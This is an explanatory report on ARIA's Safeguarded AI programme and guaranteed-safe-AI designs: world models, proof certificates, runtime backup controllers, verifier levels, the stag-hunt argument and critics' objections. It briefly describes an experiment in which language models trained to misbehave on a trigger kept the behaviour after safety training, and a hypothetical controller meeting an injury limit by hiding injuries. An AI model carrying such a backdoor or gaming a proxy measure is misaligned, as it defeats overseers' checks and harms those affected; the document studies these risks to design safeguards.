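Dalrymple's earlier plan had already combined the two kinds of uncertainty by using sets of probability distributions, which ARIA called "an elegant baseline" for the new language. The mathematics gets harder when chance and free choice alternate, because their order matters. An opponent who calls a coin toss before it lands is right half the time, but one who calls it after seeing the result is always right. At the programme's first workshop, in December 2023, researchers asked whether they could find a version of the theory in which order made no difference,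 because the lack of this property is "very inconvenient" for writing probabilistic programs.

### A language for joining models

An ontology is a list of the kinds of thing in the world and how they can be related. Early AI researchers tried to write such lists by hand, and ARIA did not want to repeat that. Dalrymple cited the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who had argued that the world's complexity is endless and that people should build into AI systems only methods for discovering it.

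ARIA therefore wanted a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people and AI systems can write many different ontologies. Differential equations are one such framework. Scientists can use them to describe both pendulums and rabbits, although the framework itself contains no information about either. They are poorly suited to describing a queue or a computer program, and each field has developed its own alternatives. ARIA listed more than a dozen kinds of model that the new framework should be able to express, from equations and games to large language models.

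A single language for all of them matters because real systems span several fields. A lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity, and progress on a vaccine affects the course of the epidemic. Epidemiologists and grid engineers use different mathematics, so anyone proving something about the grid during an epidemic must first combine their models.

ARIA hoped to do this with category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things connect and combine while ignoring most of what is inside them. The theory would have to cover several ways of joining models. The output of one model can set the parameters of another, as when the epidemic sets the demand for power. Two models can run side by side and match at a boundary, as models of neighbouring grids must match on how much power flows between them. A system can also switch between models, as a circuit does when a breaker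 opens.

Category theory offers general rules under which such combinations always produce another valid model, and the result doesn't depend on which parts one joins first. Proofs may not combine as easily as models do. Suppose engineers prove that the northern grid stays up as long as the southern grid does, and that the southern grid stays up as long as the northern one does. The two grids can still fail together even if both proofs are correct. In 2024 ARIA listed how to build a safety proof for a whole system from proofs about its parts as an open research problem.

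The language also had to let people simplify models safely. A "sound abstraction" is a coarse model that allows everything the detailed model allows, and perhaps more, so if the coarse model is safe, the detailed one is too. The model of the heated room is an example, because it covers every heater that works within its range. The language also had to let engineers update one component with only a small repair to the old proof.

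At its most optimistic, ARIA suggested that the language would be as important as the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which led to the database language SQL. ARIA began the programme with this theoretical work because most of the thesis depended on it, and offered up to £3.5 million for the first year. Applicants did not have to solve the whole problem or know all the mathematics involved. ARIA thought part of the problem was that modellers worked in separate groups that did not know one another's ideas. In its 2026 thesis, ARIA still bets on category theory and a meta-ontology.

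*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* uses chess to explain why it could be easier to describe the world than to inspect an AI system directly. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays it well is far more complicated. If other domains are like this, people will find a world model easier to read than a policy. The paper acknowledges that this is an empirical question and that the answer may differ between domains. Chess is a favourable example because people invented its rules and wrote them down.

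### A certificate for a hospital's stock

Suppose an AI system orders a drug for a hospital. Under its policy, the stock rises by one unit each day with probability 0.6 and falls by one with probability 0.4. The specification is that the probability of ever running out must be below 10⁻⁴, and the proof searcher has to produce a proof that the policy meets this specification.

The certificate is the function *V*(*n*) = (2/3)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of units in stock. One can think of *V* as a danger score. It equals 1 when the stock is empty and gets smaller as the stock grows. If there are *n* units today, the expected score tomorrow is

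0.6 × (2/3)ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.4 × (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹ = (2/3)ⁿ × (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2) = (2/3)ⁿ × (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)ⁿ

The score goes up on some days and down on others, but on average it does not change.

Suppose a huge number of hospitals all start with 23 units, and we freeze each one's score if it runs out. Their average score stays at its starting value of (2/3)²³, or about 0.00009. Every hospital that has run out has a score of 1, and no score is below zero, so if more than 0.00009 of the hospitals had run out, the average would have risen above 0.00009. The probability of ever running out is therefore at most 0.00009, and the policy meets the specification. A hospital that starts with 22 units has a score of about 0.00013, which is over the limit.

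The checker has to confirm that:

- *V* is never negative;
- *V* is at least 1 when the stock is empty;
- from any stock above zero, the expected value of *V* does not rise;
- *V* is below 10⁻⁴ at the starting stock.

The third condition covers infinitely many stock levels, but (2/3)ⁿ cancels from both sides and leaves a single sum, 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. The last condition compares two whole numbers, and it holds for 23 units because 10,000 × 2²³ (83,886,080,000) is less than 3²³ (94,143,178,827). A tester who wanted 95% confidence that the risk was below the limit would have to simulate roughly two million hospitals and decide when to stop each simulation.

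The same certificate works even if the exact probabilities are unknown. Suppose the chance of a rise varies from day to day between 0.6 and 0.7. A higher chance only lowers the expected score, so the third condition still holds for every value in the range. If the range extends down to 0.59, the condition fails and the checker correctly rejects the certificate, because at 0.59 the chance of running out from 23 units is about 0.00023, more than twice the limit.

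Trying functions of the form *x*ⁿ reduces the search for this certificate to solving a quadratic equation. A real controller may depend on dozens of quantities, and its certificate usually has no simple formula. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues trained neural networks to supply both the policy and the certificate.

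Their certificates work much like *V*, but on a different scale. The score is at most 1 at the start, and for a limit of 10⁻⁴ it must be at least 10,000 in every unsafe state. Dividing *V* by its starting value puts the hospital example in this form, with a score of about 11,223 when the stock is empty. Žikelić and colleagues also require the expected score to fall by some fixed amount at each step until the system reaches a target. This proves that the system will probably reach the target and avoid danger on the way.

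They demonstrated the method on three control tasks. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) extended it to more complicated tasks by joining policies for simple ones, each policy with its own certificate. The policies' chances of failure add up, so each one has to be safer than the whole. ARIA cited this as promising recent work. It was evidence that neural networks can find certificates, but a national grid is a far larger problem than any of these tasks.

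ARIA wanted to use more than one kind of certificate. It hoped to divide an infinite range of situations into a finite number of regions and let the proof searcher use whichever method worked best in each.

### A backup controller

Even with better methods, it may be too hard to prove in advance that a large neural network will behave safely in every situation. ARIA's alternative was to check each action just before the system takes it and to keep a safe fallback ready. Its April 2024 call for proposals described training backup controllers as "the most promising approach" to certifiable machine learning.

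ARIA took the scheme from *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021). ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, meaning software joined to physical processes.) At each step, an advanced controller proposes an action, and a backup controller extends it into a plan that ends somewhere safe. For a self-driving car, the plan might be to take the proposed action, then pull over and stop. A third program, the decision module, uses a model of the car and the road to check that the whole plan is safe.

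If the plan passes, the decision module stores it and the car takes the first action. If the plan fails, or if the check takes too long, the car continues with the last plan that passed. The proof of safety is by induction. The car starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it always has one.

Neither controller has to be trustworthy for this to work. Mehmood and colleagues showed this in a simulation of 15 F-16 fighters, flown by neural networks, crossing a circle. Without the decision module, two aircraft collided. With it, all 15 crossed while staying at least 1,500 feet apart.

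A decision module that rejected every plan would also be safe, but the car would never leave the roadside. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also proved that the advanced controller stays in charge all the time if it always chooses actions from which recovery is possible and the other two programs do their jobs perfectly. Real components will not meet that standard, so the system will switch to its backup more often than it needs to.

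The scheme makes verification easier because the backup only has to be safe, not good at the task. But the backup must stay safe for long enough, and some systems, such as a hospital's power supply, can't just stop as a car can. The scheme also gets harder to apply when each check gives only a high probability of safety, as it would in ARIA's version, because the chances of error add up. Žikelić and colleagues warned of this problem in earlier methods that check actions one at a time. At one check a second, with a one-in-a-million risk each time, the total risk could reach one in 10,000 in 100 seconds.

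ARIA also wanted software to compare incoming data with the world model while the system runs, and to raise an alarm when they don't match. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests adding an expiry date, like the time limits in Dalrymple's earlier plan. On that date the system moves to a safe state unless it passes verification again. The proof then has to cover only a limited period, which makes it easier to find.

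### Guaranteed safe AI and its levels

ARIA's design belonged to a larger family of designs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in May 2024, three months after the thesis, gave the family its name. Dalrymple wrote the paper with 16 others, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Tegmark, Omohundro and Ammann. At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had discovered how similar their ideas were.

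In the paper's formal definition, a guaranteed safe AI system has four parts: a policy, a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. In the hospital example, the policy is the rule for ordering the drug, the number is the probability of ever running out, and the verifier shows that this probability is at most 0.00009.

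The definition is broad enough that either a black-box simulator or a set of equations audited by experts could serve as a world model, but the two do not deserve the same confidence. The paper therefore grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Component | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none | 3: models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
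| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise | 7: everything that people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | 0: no numerical guarantee | 6: a method that would cover every case if it ran forever | 10: a proven limit, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Developers can mix the levels within one system, for example by describing a car's sensors very rigorously and its passengers much more loosely. They also don't always need to aim for the highest levels. Nobody knows how to write down everything that people want. A verifier at level 9, which proves a limit but may produce an unreadable proof, is good enough if the checker is sound. According to the paper, such a checker can be a few hundred lines of code.

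The paper puts strong guarantees at verifier levels 8 to 10. The original gatekeeper, with its proof certificates, belongs at level 9. Later in 2024, ARIA revised the thesis to accept level 7 as well, because nobody yet knew whether AI systems could find the proofs. A level 7 verifier searches for the worst cases and would eventually cover every case, but when it stops, it gives no figure for how much it has missed.

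A "certificate" at level 7 is a record of a randomised calculation. The checker can confirm that each step was valid and that the random numbers came from a public source, so nobody could have picked a lucky run, but not that the answer is close to the truth. This was a significant retreat from what Dalrymple had originally promised, because a limit of 10⁻⁴ is not worth much if the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of ten at deployment. The method could still be much better than an ordinary evaluation, since it starts from an explicit world model and looks for the worst case.

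### Three claims to refute

ARIA divided the programme into three areas and gave each one a sceptical claim to disprove.

The tooling area, which ARIA at first called "scaffolding", was meant to address the objection that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. Its researchers would develop the modelling language, the software to store models and check proofs, and an interface that people without mathematical training could use. The work would count as a success if experts on power grids or epidemics could write and refine models and specifications with these tools.

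The machine-learning area was meant to address the objection that, even if such specifications are possible, an AI system trained to meet them could never compete economically. Its researchers would train a controller, with proven limits on the probability of harm, for an important and complex system. The controller would have to perform better than uncertified ones and cope better with unexpected problems. ARIA would accept a demonstration in simulation, which could show that certified AI is competitive but not that the world model matches reality.

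The applications area faced the objection that nobody would use certified systems even if they worked, because ordinary AI would be cheaper or more convenient. Disproving this would require an organisation to put one into regular use. ARIA looked for problems that scientists already understand but that have too many interacting parts for current methods, such as managing supply chains or running clinical trials. It wanted at least one demonstration in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

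Each claim builds on the one before it, so a failure in tooling would have made the other two much harder to refute. ARIA nevertheless thought that success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile. If all three succeeded, it believed it would have found a path to safe transformative AI. It also included a game-theoretic model of why rival developers might agree to follow that path.

The areas also had different rules about secrecy and ownership. The tooling would be open source and free of restrictive patents, partly so that countries that distrust one another could check each other's certificates with the same software. Companies in the applications area could keep ownership of what they made. A single UK institution would do the machine-learning work under strong security, and a board would decide what to publish.

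ARIA wanted this secrecy because a method for making AI systems obey any specification would also work for a malicious one. It initially asked the machine-learning area to work out how the public should help set the specifications. In the 2024 revision, ARIA moved that job to the tooling area, where several academic groups could study it in the open. That left the secure institution with the technical work, and ARIA was still unsure whether it could attract a strong enough team to the UK to do it.

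## Why the agency paid for it: the case made in 2024

ARIA began its public case for the design by noting that hardly anyone else was working on it. The agency then argued that certified AI could run infrastructure that ordinary AI is too unreliable to run, and could give rival developers a reason to stop racing each other.

### Neglect as a reason to pay

According to ARIA's thesis, people who called quantitative guarantees impractical meant that even if the method worked, it would take too long and be worth too little compared with using frontier models directly.

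Such doubts would count against the idea with most review panels, but ARIA's tests favour neglected ideas. *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (Dalrymple, 2023), which defined the opportunity space, requires such a space to be important if true, under-explored relative to its potential impact, and ripe for new talent, perspectives or resources.

Under these tests, the field's doubts help to explain why the area is under-explored. The doubts don't count against the programme under "important if true", which is a test of what an idea would be worth if it worked. If success were worth £2 billion, the low end of the "billions" that ARIA hoped for, a 3% chance of success would be enough to justify the £59 million. But the same calculation would also justify bad ideas with large imagined payoffs, and the thesis gives no estimate of the programme's chances.

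As evidence of neglect, Dalrymple reported that fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mention keywords related to mathematical proof or similar formal methods. This figure probably understates the amount of work, since many verification researchers publish at their own conferences, and ARIA's thesis cites several of these. A keyword count also cannot show whether AI researchers had overlooked proof or had considered it and given up.

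Dalrymple argued that recent progress made the work timely. Verification methods could now handle some neural networks with more than 100 million parameters, and language models had begun to help with proofs, in many cases only that year. The work on neural networks mostly concerned properties of the network itself, such as whether a tiny change to an image changes the network's answer. ARIA acknowledges in its thesis that such properties are not enough to define physical safety of any kind.

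ARIA also had to argue that the popular methods were inadequate. It cited an experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when they saw a trigger, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Dalrymple's example was the game of Go, where programs far stronger than any human still lose to odd strategies designed to exploit them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) went further and argued that the guaranteed safe approach was necessary. The experiments show that good test results can hide serious faults, but not that proof would do better in a setting as complicated as a power grid.

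### The economic case

ARIA's economic case does not depend on worries about rogue AI. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) put the cost of balancing Britain's power grid in 2022–23 at £7 billion. A 1% saving would be £70 million a year, more than the whole programme's budget. The launch statement did not estimate how much a certified controller would save. Some of the cost is payments to power stations for changing their output, which better software could reduce but not eliminate.

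ARIA looked for applications that could be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year if mastered at large scale. Its list included grids, supply chains, clinical trials, mobile networks, medical devices, air traffic control and research planning. Each application needed an existing method to compare with the new one. ARIA also wanted fields where poor reliability was the main barrier to using AI.

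That last condition matters because a proof is worth much more to some users than to others. An advertising company can tolerate an AI system that is sometimes wrong, but a grid operator can't, so a proof might determine whether the operator uses AI at all. Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, made the same argument at the launch, saying that people would get the benefits of AI only if they could verify its outputs and rely on them.

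ARIA compared the guarantees it wanted with those in nuclear power and passenger aviation. The comparison supports the claim that people will pay for very high reliability, but gives less support to the claim that they need proofs, because both industries also depend on testing, inspections, backup systems and accident investigations.

### A game between two developers

The economic case would justify research on verified controllers for particular industries. ARIA hoped for something much larger, a worldwide scientific consensus that developers could do well while using frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. ARIA thought rival developers might agree to hold off on unrestricted AI if these systems could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years and, in the meantime, earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would.

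An appendix to ARIA's thesis sets out the reasoning as a game between two players, who could be companies or states. Each player chooses either mainstream AI or "safe design", which means using superhuman AI only with guarantees until the danger has passed. A player who wins the race with mainstream AI and no accident scores 1, the best outcome. If either player causes an accident, both score 0. A player who loses the race to mainstream AI scores 0.10 if there is no accident.

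Safe design costs the players money because it rules out many uses of AI. For the case in which the programme succeeds, ARIA assumed that safe design would earn 16.9% of mainstream AI's value for ten years and the full value afterwards. It discounted future earnings by 5.33% a year, the US central bank's interest rate at the time. At that rate the first ten years contain 40.5% of all future value, and the rest contains 59.5%. Safe design without an accident is therefore worth

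0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 = 0.66

ARIA put the probability of an accident at 50% with mainstream AI and 0.6% with safe design. If one player chooses mainstream AI and the other chooses safe design, the safe player has only a 5% chance of winning the race. A safe winner shares the benefits, giving the loser at least 99% as much as it keeps.

These assumptions are enough to work out every payoff:

- If both players choose safe design, each can expect about 0.66.
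- If both choose mainstream AI, each has an even chance of scoring 1 or 0.10, which averages 0.55. The 50% risk of an accident halves this to 0.28.
- A mainstream player facing a safe one wins 95% of the time, but half of those wins end in an accident, which leaves 0.475. The chance of losing to a generous safe winner adds 0.03, for a total of 0.51.
- A safe player facing a mainstream one gets 0.03 from the occasional win and 0.05 from losing without an accident, for a total of 0.08.

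| | The other player chooses safe design | The other player chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose safe design** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **You choose mainstream AI** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

If the other player chooses safe design, choosing it too gives you 0.66 rather than 0.51. If the other player chooses mainstream AI, doing the same gives you 0.28 rather than 0.08. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together, though either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts the other will go after a hare.

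The players therefore need to trust each other. If *q* is your probability that the other player will choose safe design, the two choices are equally good when

0.66*q* + 0.08(1 − *q*) = 0.51*q* + 0.28(1 − *q*)

This gives *q* = 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. A player less confident than that should choose mainstream AI, even though both players would do better by cooperating.

ARIA thought that the players' beliefs in 2024 ruled out even this much cooperation. It assumed they expected safe design to take 30 years and to earn only 3% of mainstream AI's value in the meantime. With those figures, mutual safety is worth 0.23, less than the 0.28 from racing, so neither player would want an agreement, a situation ARIA called a deadlock.

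A successful programme was supposed to change these beliefs to 13 years and 6%. Mutual safety would then be worth 0.53, slightly more than the 0.50 from choosing mainstream AI against a safe player, which would barely make the game a stag hunt. Each player would still need to be about 87% confident that the other would choose safety, so on ARIA's own figures the programme could have made cooperation rational but left it unlikely.

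### How much rests on the accident risk

The 50% risk of an accident is an assumption, which ARIA described as "minimally confident" and justified with an argument about what to believe when one knows nothing. If the true answer is either "accident" or "no accident", an estimate of 50% can be off by at most 50 percentage points, while any other estimate could be off by more. The argument is reasonable for someone who knows nothing, but it uses no evidence about AI.

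The result changes if the risk is 10% and everything else stays the same:

| | The other player chooses safe design | The other player chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose safe design** | 0.66 | 0.12 |
| **You choose mainstream AI** | 0.89 | 0.50 |

Mainstream AI is now the better choice whatever the other player does, even though both players would still prefer mutual safety (0.66) to a race (0.50). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust can't solve it, because even a player who is certain the other will cooperate does better by breaking the agreement. If ARIA's other figures stay the same, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the accident risk falls below about 34%.

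ARIA published a chart of how the payoffs change with the accident risk, using a discount rate of 1%. At that rate, ten years of lower earnings cost the players much less, and the game remains a stag hunt until the risk falls to about 9%. At a risk of 10%, each player would have to be 97% sure that the other would cooperate. The case for cooperation therefore depends on both the accident risk and how much the players care about the distant future.

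Dalrymple later described the problem in similar terms in a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. Dalrymple said that coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50% or more, but that people's estimates had been falling since about 2024 and slowing down had become "a dominated strategy" for many players. As in the second table, these players do better by racing, whatever the others do.

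The length of the delay also matters a great deal. In the interview, Dalrymple recalled estimating in 2022 that the work would take five to ten years, while Connor Leahy, who ran an AI safety company, expected 30 to 60. If the other assumptions hold, a 30-year delay makes the game a prisoner's dilemma even with a 50% accident risk, and a 60-year delay makes it a deadlock.

By contrast, the economic value of safe design makes little difference. If safe design earned nothing for ten years, mutual safety would still be worth 0.59 and the game would still be a stag hunt, although each player would need about 70% confidence in the other instead of 57%. The accident risk for safe design could also rise from 0.6% to 24% before the game stopped being a stag hunt.

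ARIA's case depends heavily on a less obvious assumption, that a safe winner would share nearly everything and a mainstream winner would leave the loser with a tenth. This makes safe design attractive even if mainstream AI never causes an accident, because mutual safety is worth 0.66 and a race is worth 0.55 on average. If safe winners were as selfish as mainstream ones, mutual safety would be worth only 0.36, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma at the 50% risk ARIA assumed. An agreement to share the benefits, which a research programme can't supply, would therefore be as important as the proofs.

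The game shows what would have to be true for the strategy to work, but it gives little reason to think those things were true. By May 2026 ARIA had concluded that timely international consensus was less likely, and its new thesis relied on the economic case and on making society more resilient.

### Why this idea and not another

ARIA's mandate explains how it could fund such a proposal. In ARIA's *Annual report and accounts 2023-24*, the chief executive wrote that the founding directors had looked for breakthroughs that were unlikely because the ideas were "too speculative, too hard, or too interdisciplinary". Dalrymple's plan was arguably all of these. The evidence for this explanation is good, since ARIA said before, during and after the launch that it was funding the research partly because others had neglected it.

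But the mandate applied equally to every director, so it made Dalrymple's idea eligible without favouring it over others. The directors had defined seven opportunity spaces between them, in fields including climate, health and manufacturing, and there must be thousands of other neglected ideas that ARIA could have funded.

Britain's strength in formal methods and category theory might have been a reason for the agency to fund the programme. Besides the main programme, ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 smaller projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. At least four involve researchers at British universities: two at Oxford, one at Edinburgh, and one shared by Manchester and Birmingham. One of the Oxford researchers, Sam Staton, had co-written work on probabilistic programming that the thesis cites.

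These projects show that Britain had people who could do the work, which probably made the programme easier to staff. Any influence on ARIA's decision to fund it is an inference, because the programme's thesis does not cite national expertise as a reason. The thesis also draws heavily on category theorists in the United States, and ARIA doubted that it could find a strong enough machine-learning team in the UK.

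The timing suggests a political reason for the funding. The UK hosted the Bletchley summit at the start of November 2023 and set up its AI Safety Institute the same month. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had helped organise the summit for the prime minister. Dalrymple (2023) published the opportunity space on 23 November, and ARIA launched the programme in April 2024.

The idea, however, was older than the summit. Dalrymple had posted the plan online in December 2022, and the government didn't announce the summit until the following June. ARIA (2023) announced Dalrymple's appointment on 11 September, seven weeks before the summit. Wonkhe, a higher-education news site, was already describing the job as mobilising resources around "mathematical approaches to guarantee safe and reliable AI". The political mood may have helped with the appointment, but the plan predated it.

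Politics could more easily have affected the size of the budget. When the thesis came out in February 2024, an Alignment Forum post, *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, predicted that Dalrymple would give out between £10 million and £50 million over three years. Two months later ARIA announced £59 million over four. That is weak evidence that the budget grew, since the longer period accounts for some of the difference and the earlier range may have been a guess. Ministers do not choose ARIA's programmes, and none of the published documents shows that they asked for this one.

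ARIA adapted the programme to government policy after the launch. In its revised thesis, it added a section on international collaborations "pioneered by the UK" and explained how its work differed from that of the AI Safety Institute. The institute would do technical work that directly informed policy, while ARIA would fund basic research that might open up new options in three to ten years. These additions came too late to explain why the programme existed, though they help explain how ARIA presented it.

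The documents best support a simpler explanation, that ARIA hired someone who already believed in the idea. In September 2023, Womersley commented on the new directors in *Funding agency’s new team look like brilliant people, but that’s not enough*, describing them as the people who would set the direction of ARIA's research programmes. The Alignment Forum post called the thesis "Davidad's agenda", and its writer saw the plan as the most credible alternative to building ever-larger language models.

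Dalrymple's own account fits this. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that all the work from 2022 to 2025 had rested on the premise that researchers would develop a safe method of using AI and international coordination would then ensure that every player with enough computing power followed it. ARIA's game is a formal version of that premise. The agency therefore adopted the strategic case when it hired Dalrymple, and that decision may have mattered more than any later one about the programme. The public record does not show how Gur and the board weighed the plan against other uses of the money.

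ARIA's other spending also suggests that it was backing a person rather than a settled view of AI. In March 2024, a month before it launched Safeguarded AI, the agency started a programme to train AI systems at 0.1% of the current cost, TNW reported. Cheaper training could help safe developers, but it would also let many more developers join the race that Dalrymple wanted to stop. If ARIA had adopted his strategic argument as policy, it would have had good reason to hesitate before funding both programmes.

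## What critics said and what defenders answered

The dispute over guaranteed safe AI is mostly about how much of the world people can describe well enough to prove anything about it, and whether anyone would use the resulting systems. Critics rarely objected to proof itself. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing tool used by about a million developers, likes formal verification and wants AI safety researchers to keep working on it, but argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many of its advocates had promised far too much.

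### When the model is wrong

Engineers had formally checked the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars in 2021. The check ruled out certain errors inside the computer, but it did not cover the descent through the atmosphere or the effects of a transistor failing on the way.

The certificate for the hospital's drug stock has the same limitation. It showed that a hospital starting with 23 units has at most a 0.00009 chance of ever running out, if the stock rises by one unit each day with probability 0.6 and otherwise falls by one. Suppose the true probability of a rise is 0.55. The chance of running out is then

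(0.45/0.55)²³ ≈ 0.0099

That is about 1 in 100, or 111 times the certified figure. The proof is still valid, and the checker will still accept it.

A small error has such a large effect because it compounds. Each extra unit of stock multiplies the danger by 0.667 in the model but by 0.818 in reality. The real factor is only 23% larger, but over 23 units the difference grows to a factor of 111. Certificates for very rare events often depend on long chains of multiplications like this, so they can be very sensitive to the numbers in the model.

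*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a world model should include its own uncertainty. If the engineers put the probability of a rise anywhere from 0.55 to 0.6, the old certificate fails, and the hospital needs 46 units instead of 23 to meet the limit of one in 10,000. If the range goes down to 0.52, it needs 116. If the range includes 0.5, no stock is large enough, because a stock that is as likely to fall as to rise will eventually run out. Including uncertainty therefore protects people from a wrong model, but it makes the system more expensive and can make the proof impossible.

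The paper also covers the chance that the model as a whole is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep this extra risk below one in 10,000 over a year, the model's chance of failing on any one day must be at most about one in 3.65 million. The formula is correct, but the proof gives no value for ε, so engineers have to estimate it from experience with the model, which is the kind of sampled evidence the proof was meant to improve on.

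Defenders also suggest watching the system while it runs and switching to a backup when the data stop matching the model. In the hospital example, simply counting the days on which stock rises would be too slow. Telling a daily probability of 0.55 from one of 0.6, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 1,050 days of records, and the hospitals that run out of stock do so after 230 days on average.

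A cruder rule works much better. If the stock never falls by more than one unit a day, a hospital with 10 units left has at least 10 days, so an emergency supplier who can deliver within nine days will always arrive in time, whatever the probabilities are. This backup needs a much weaker assumption than the certificate did, although a bus crash that uses ten units in an afternoon would break it. Monitoring works well where trouble builds gradually, but it helps less against a single irreversible act, such as releasing a virus.

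For some dangers, scientists hardly have a model on which to base a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted DNA synthesis machines to make only products proven safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an exceptionally simple cell. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, and a new virus could take years to do its damage.

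*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes a more modest version among its easier projects, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof requires a list of forbidden sequences rather than a model of the human body, so it is close to ordinary software verification. But it does not protect against a pathogen missing from the list, and a more ambitious example in the same paper still requires a limit on the risk of harmful uses.

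A correct proof about a machine is useful only if the real machine matches the one in the proof. A buyer can check the proof on a laptop but cannot easily check the wiring for a hidden back door. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering. Such a machine would be much harder to tamper with after it leaves the factory, but someone trustworthy would still have to inspect the factory. Proof certificates might therefore reduce how much rival countries need to trust each other, but by less than defenders suggested.

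Defenders also argue that all safety methods depend on beliefs about the world, and that a world model only makes those beliefs explicit. That is right, and this dependence counts against testing as much as against proof. They add that an AI system able to carry out an elaborate plan against humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so if such systems are possible, accurate world models must be possible too. This argument is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the results of one plan, while a verifier has to cover everything the system might do. The attacker's knowledge could also be stored in a neural network in a form that nobody can audit.

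Hatfield-Dodds thought that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to be convinced that the model is accurate. He thought it would be better to ask directly what could go wrong and why. That is probably good advice for a simple system. But a list of dangers does not show whether a particular grid controller avoids them under all combinations of faults and weather, and people cannot check every combination by hand.

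### Saying what counts as harm

Even with a perfect model, people would have to state what the system must not do. Programmers can prove that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, because the definition of that fault concerns only the program. It is much harder to prove that the program never damages anything else on the internet. A series of ordinary requests might set off an unknown bug in somebody's database server. To rule that out, the specification would have to cover every server the program could reach, including its undiscovered bugs.

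*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes much of the difficulty of defining harm. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Using an easier measure in place of harm creates another problem, because a capable system may find ways to improve the measure without reducing the harm. For instance, a factory controller with a limit on reported injuries could meet it by making injuries harder to report.

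Defenders mainly reply that the programme can choose tasks for which safety is easy to define. ARIA had accepted in 2023 that "formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible" and proposed to use formal methods for particular ambitious tasks instead. Engineers can also specify the behaviour of a whole system without specifying each part. For example, they can define a collision fairly easily, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

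ARIA's formula compares the controller with doing nothing, which makes the specification even easier to write because nobody has to decide who is to blame for a storm. The specification must still define "harmed". For a power grid, that could mean losing electricity for more than a few minutes. There is no comparable definition for a chatbot that gives marriage advice, and comparing the chatbot with doing nothing does not provide one.

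A proposed bet about a lock quickly ran into the difficulty of writing a specification. *Provably Safe AI* (2024), by Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro, proposed projects for the field, including a lock that provably could not be picked. In the discussion, Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would attempt it, or that it would fail in design or manufacture, or that the lock would turn out to be pickable. Goldhaber wanted to take the bet, and they began to discuss what would count as picking. Presumably, using a robot arm to take the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket would not. One participant argued against settling the definition in advance, because any specification would have unforeseen holes and finding a good one was a large part of the challenge. They considered letting an arbiter decide the bet.

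The critics have the stronger argument here, since a lock is far simpler than a hospital. But an incomplete specification can still be worth having, because a lock that thieves could open only by stealing the key would be better than most locks on sale.

Defenders argue that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should aim for. That is true of training but less true of testing, because a red-teamer can recognise harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to forbid. A proof checker only checks a system against its formal specification, which is a good reason to keep testing systems that have passed.

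### How large a network can be verified

Hatfield-Dodds also objected that neural networks are far too large to verify. Researchers in this field hold an annual competition, so there are current figures. Each problem in it consists of a network, a property and a time limit. König, in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, gives the usual property for a network *f* that classifies images:

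For every *x* with ‖*x* − *x*₀‖∞ ≤ ε: *f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₀)

Here *x*₀ is the original image. The property holds if the network gives the same answer for every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than ε. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a valid counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

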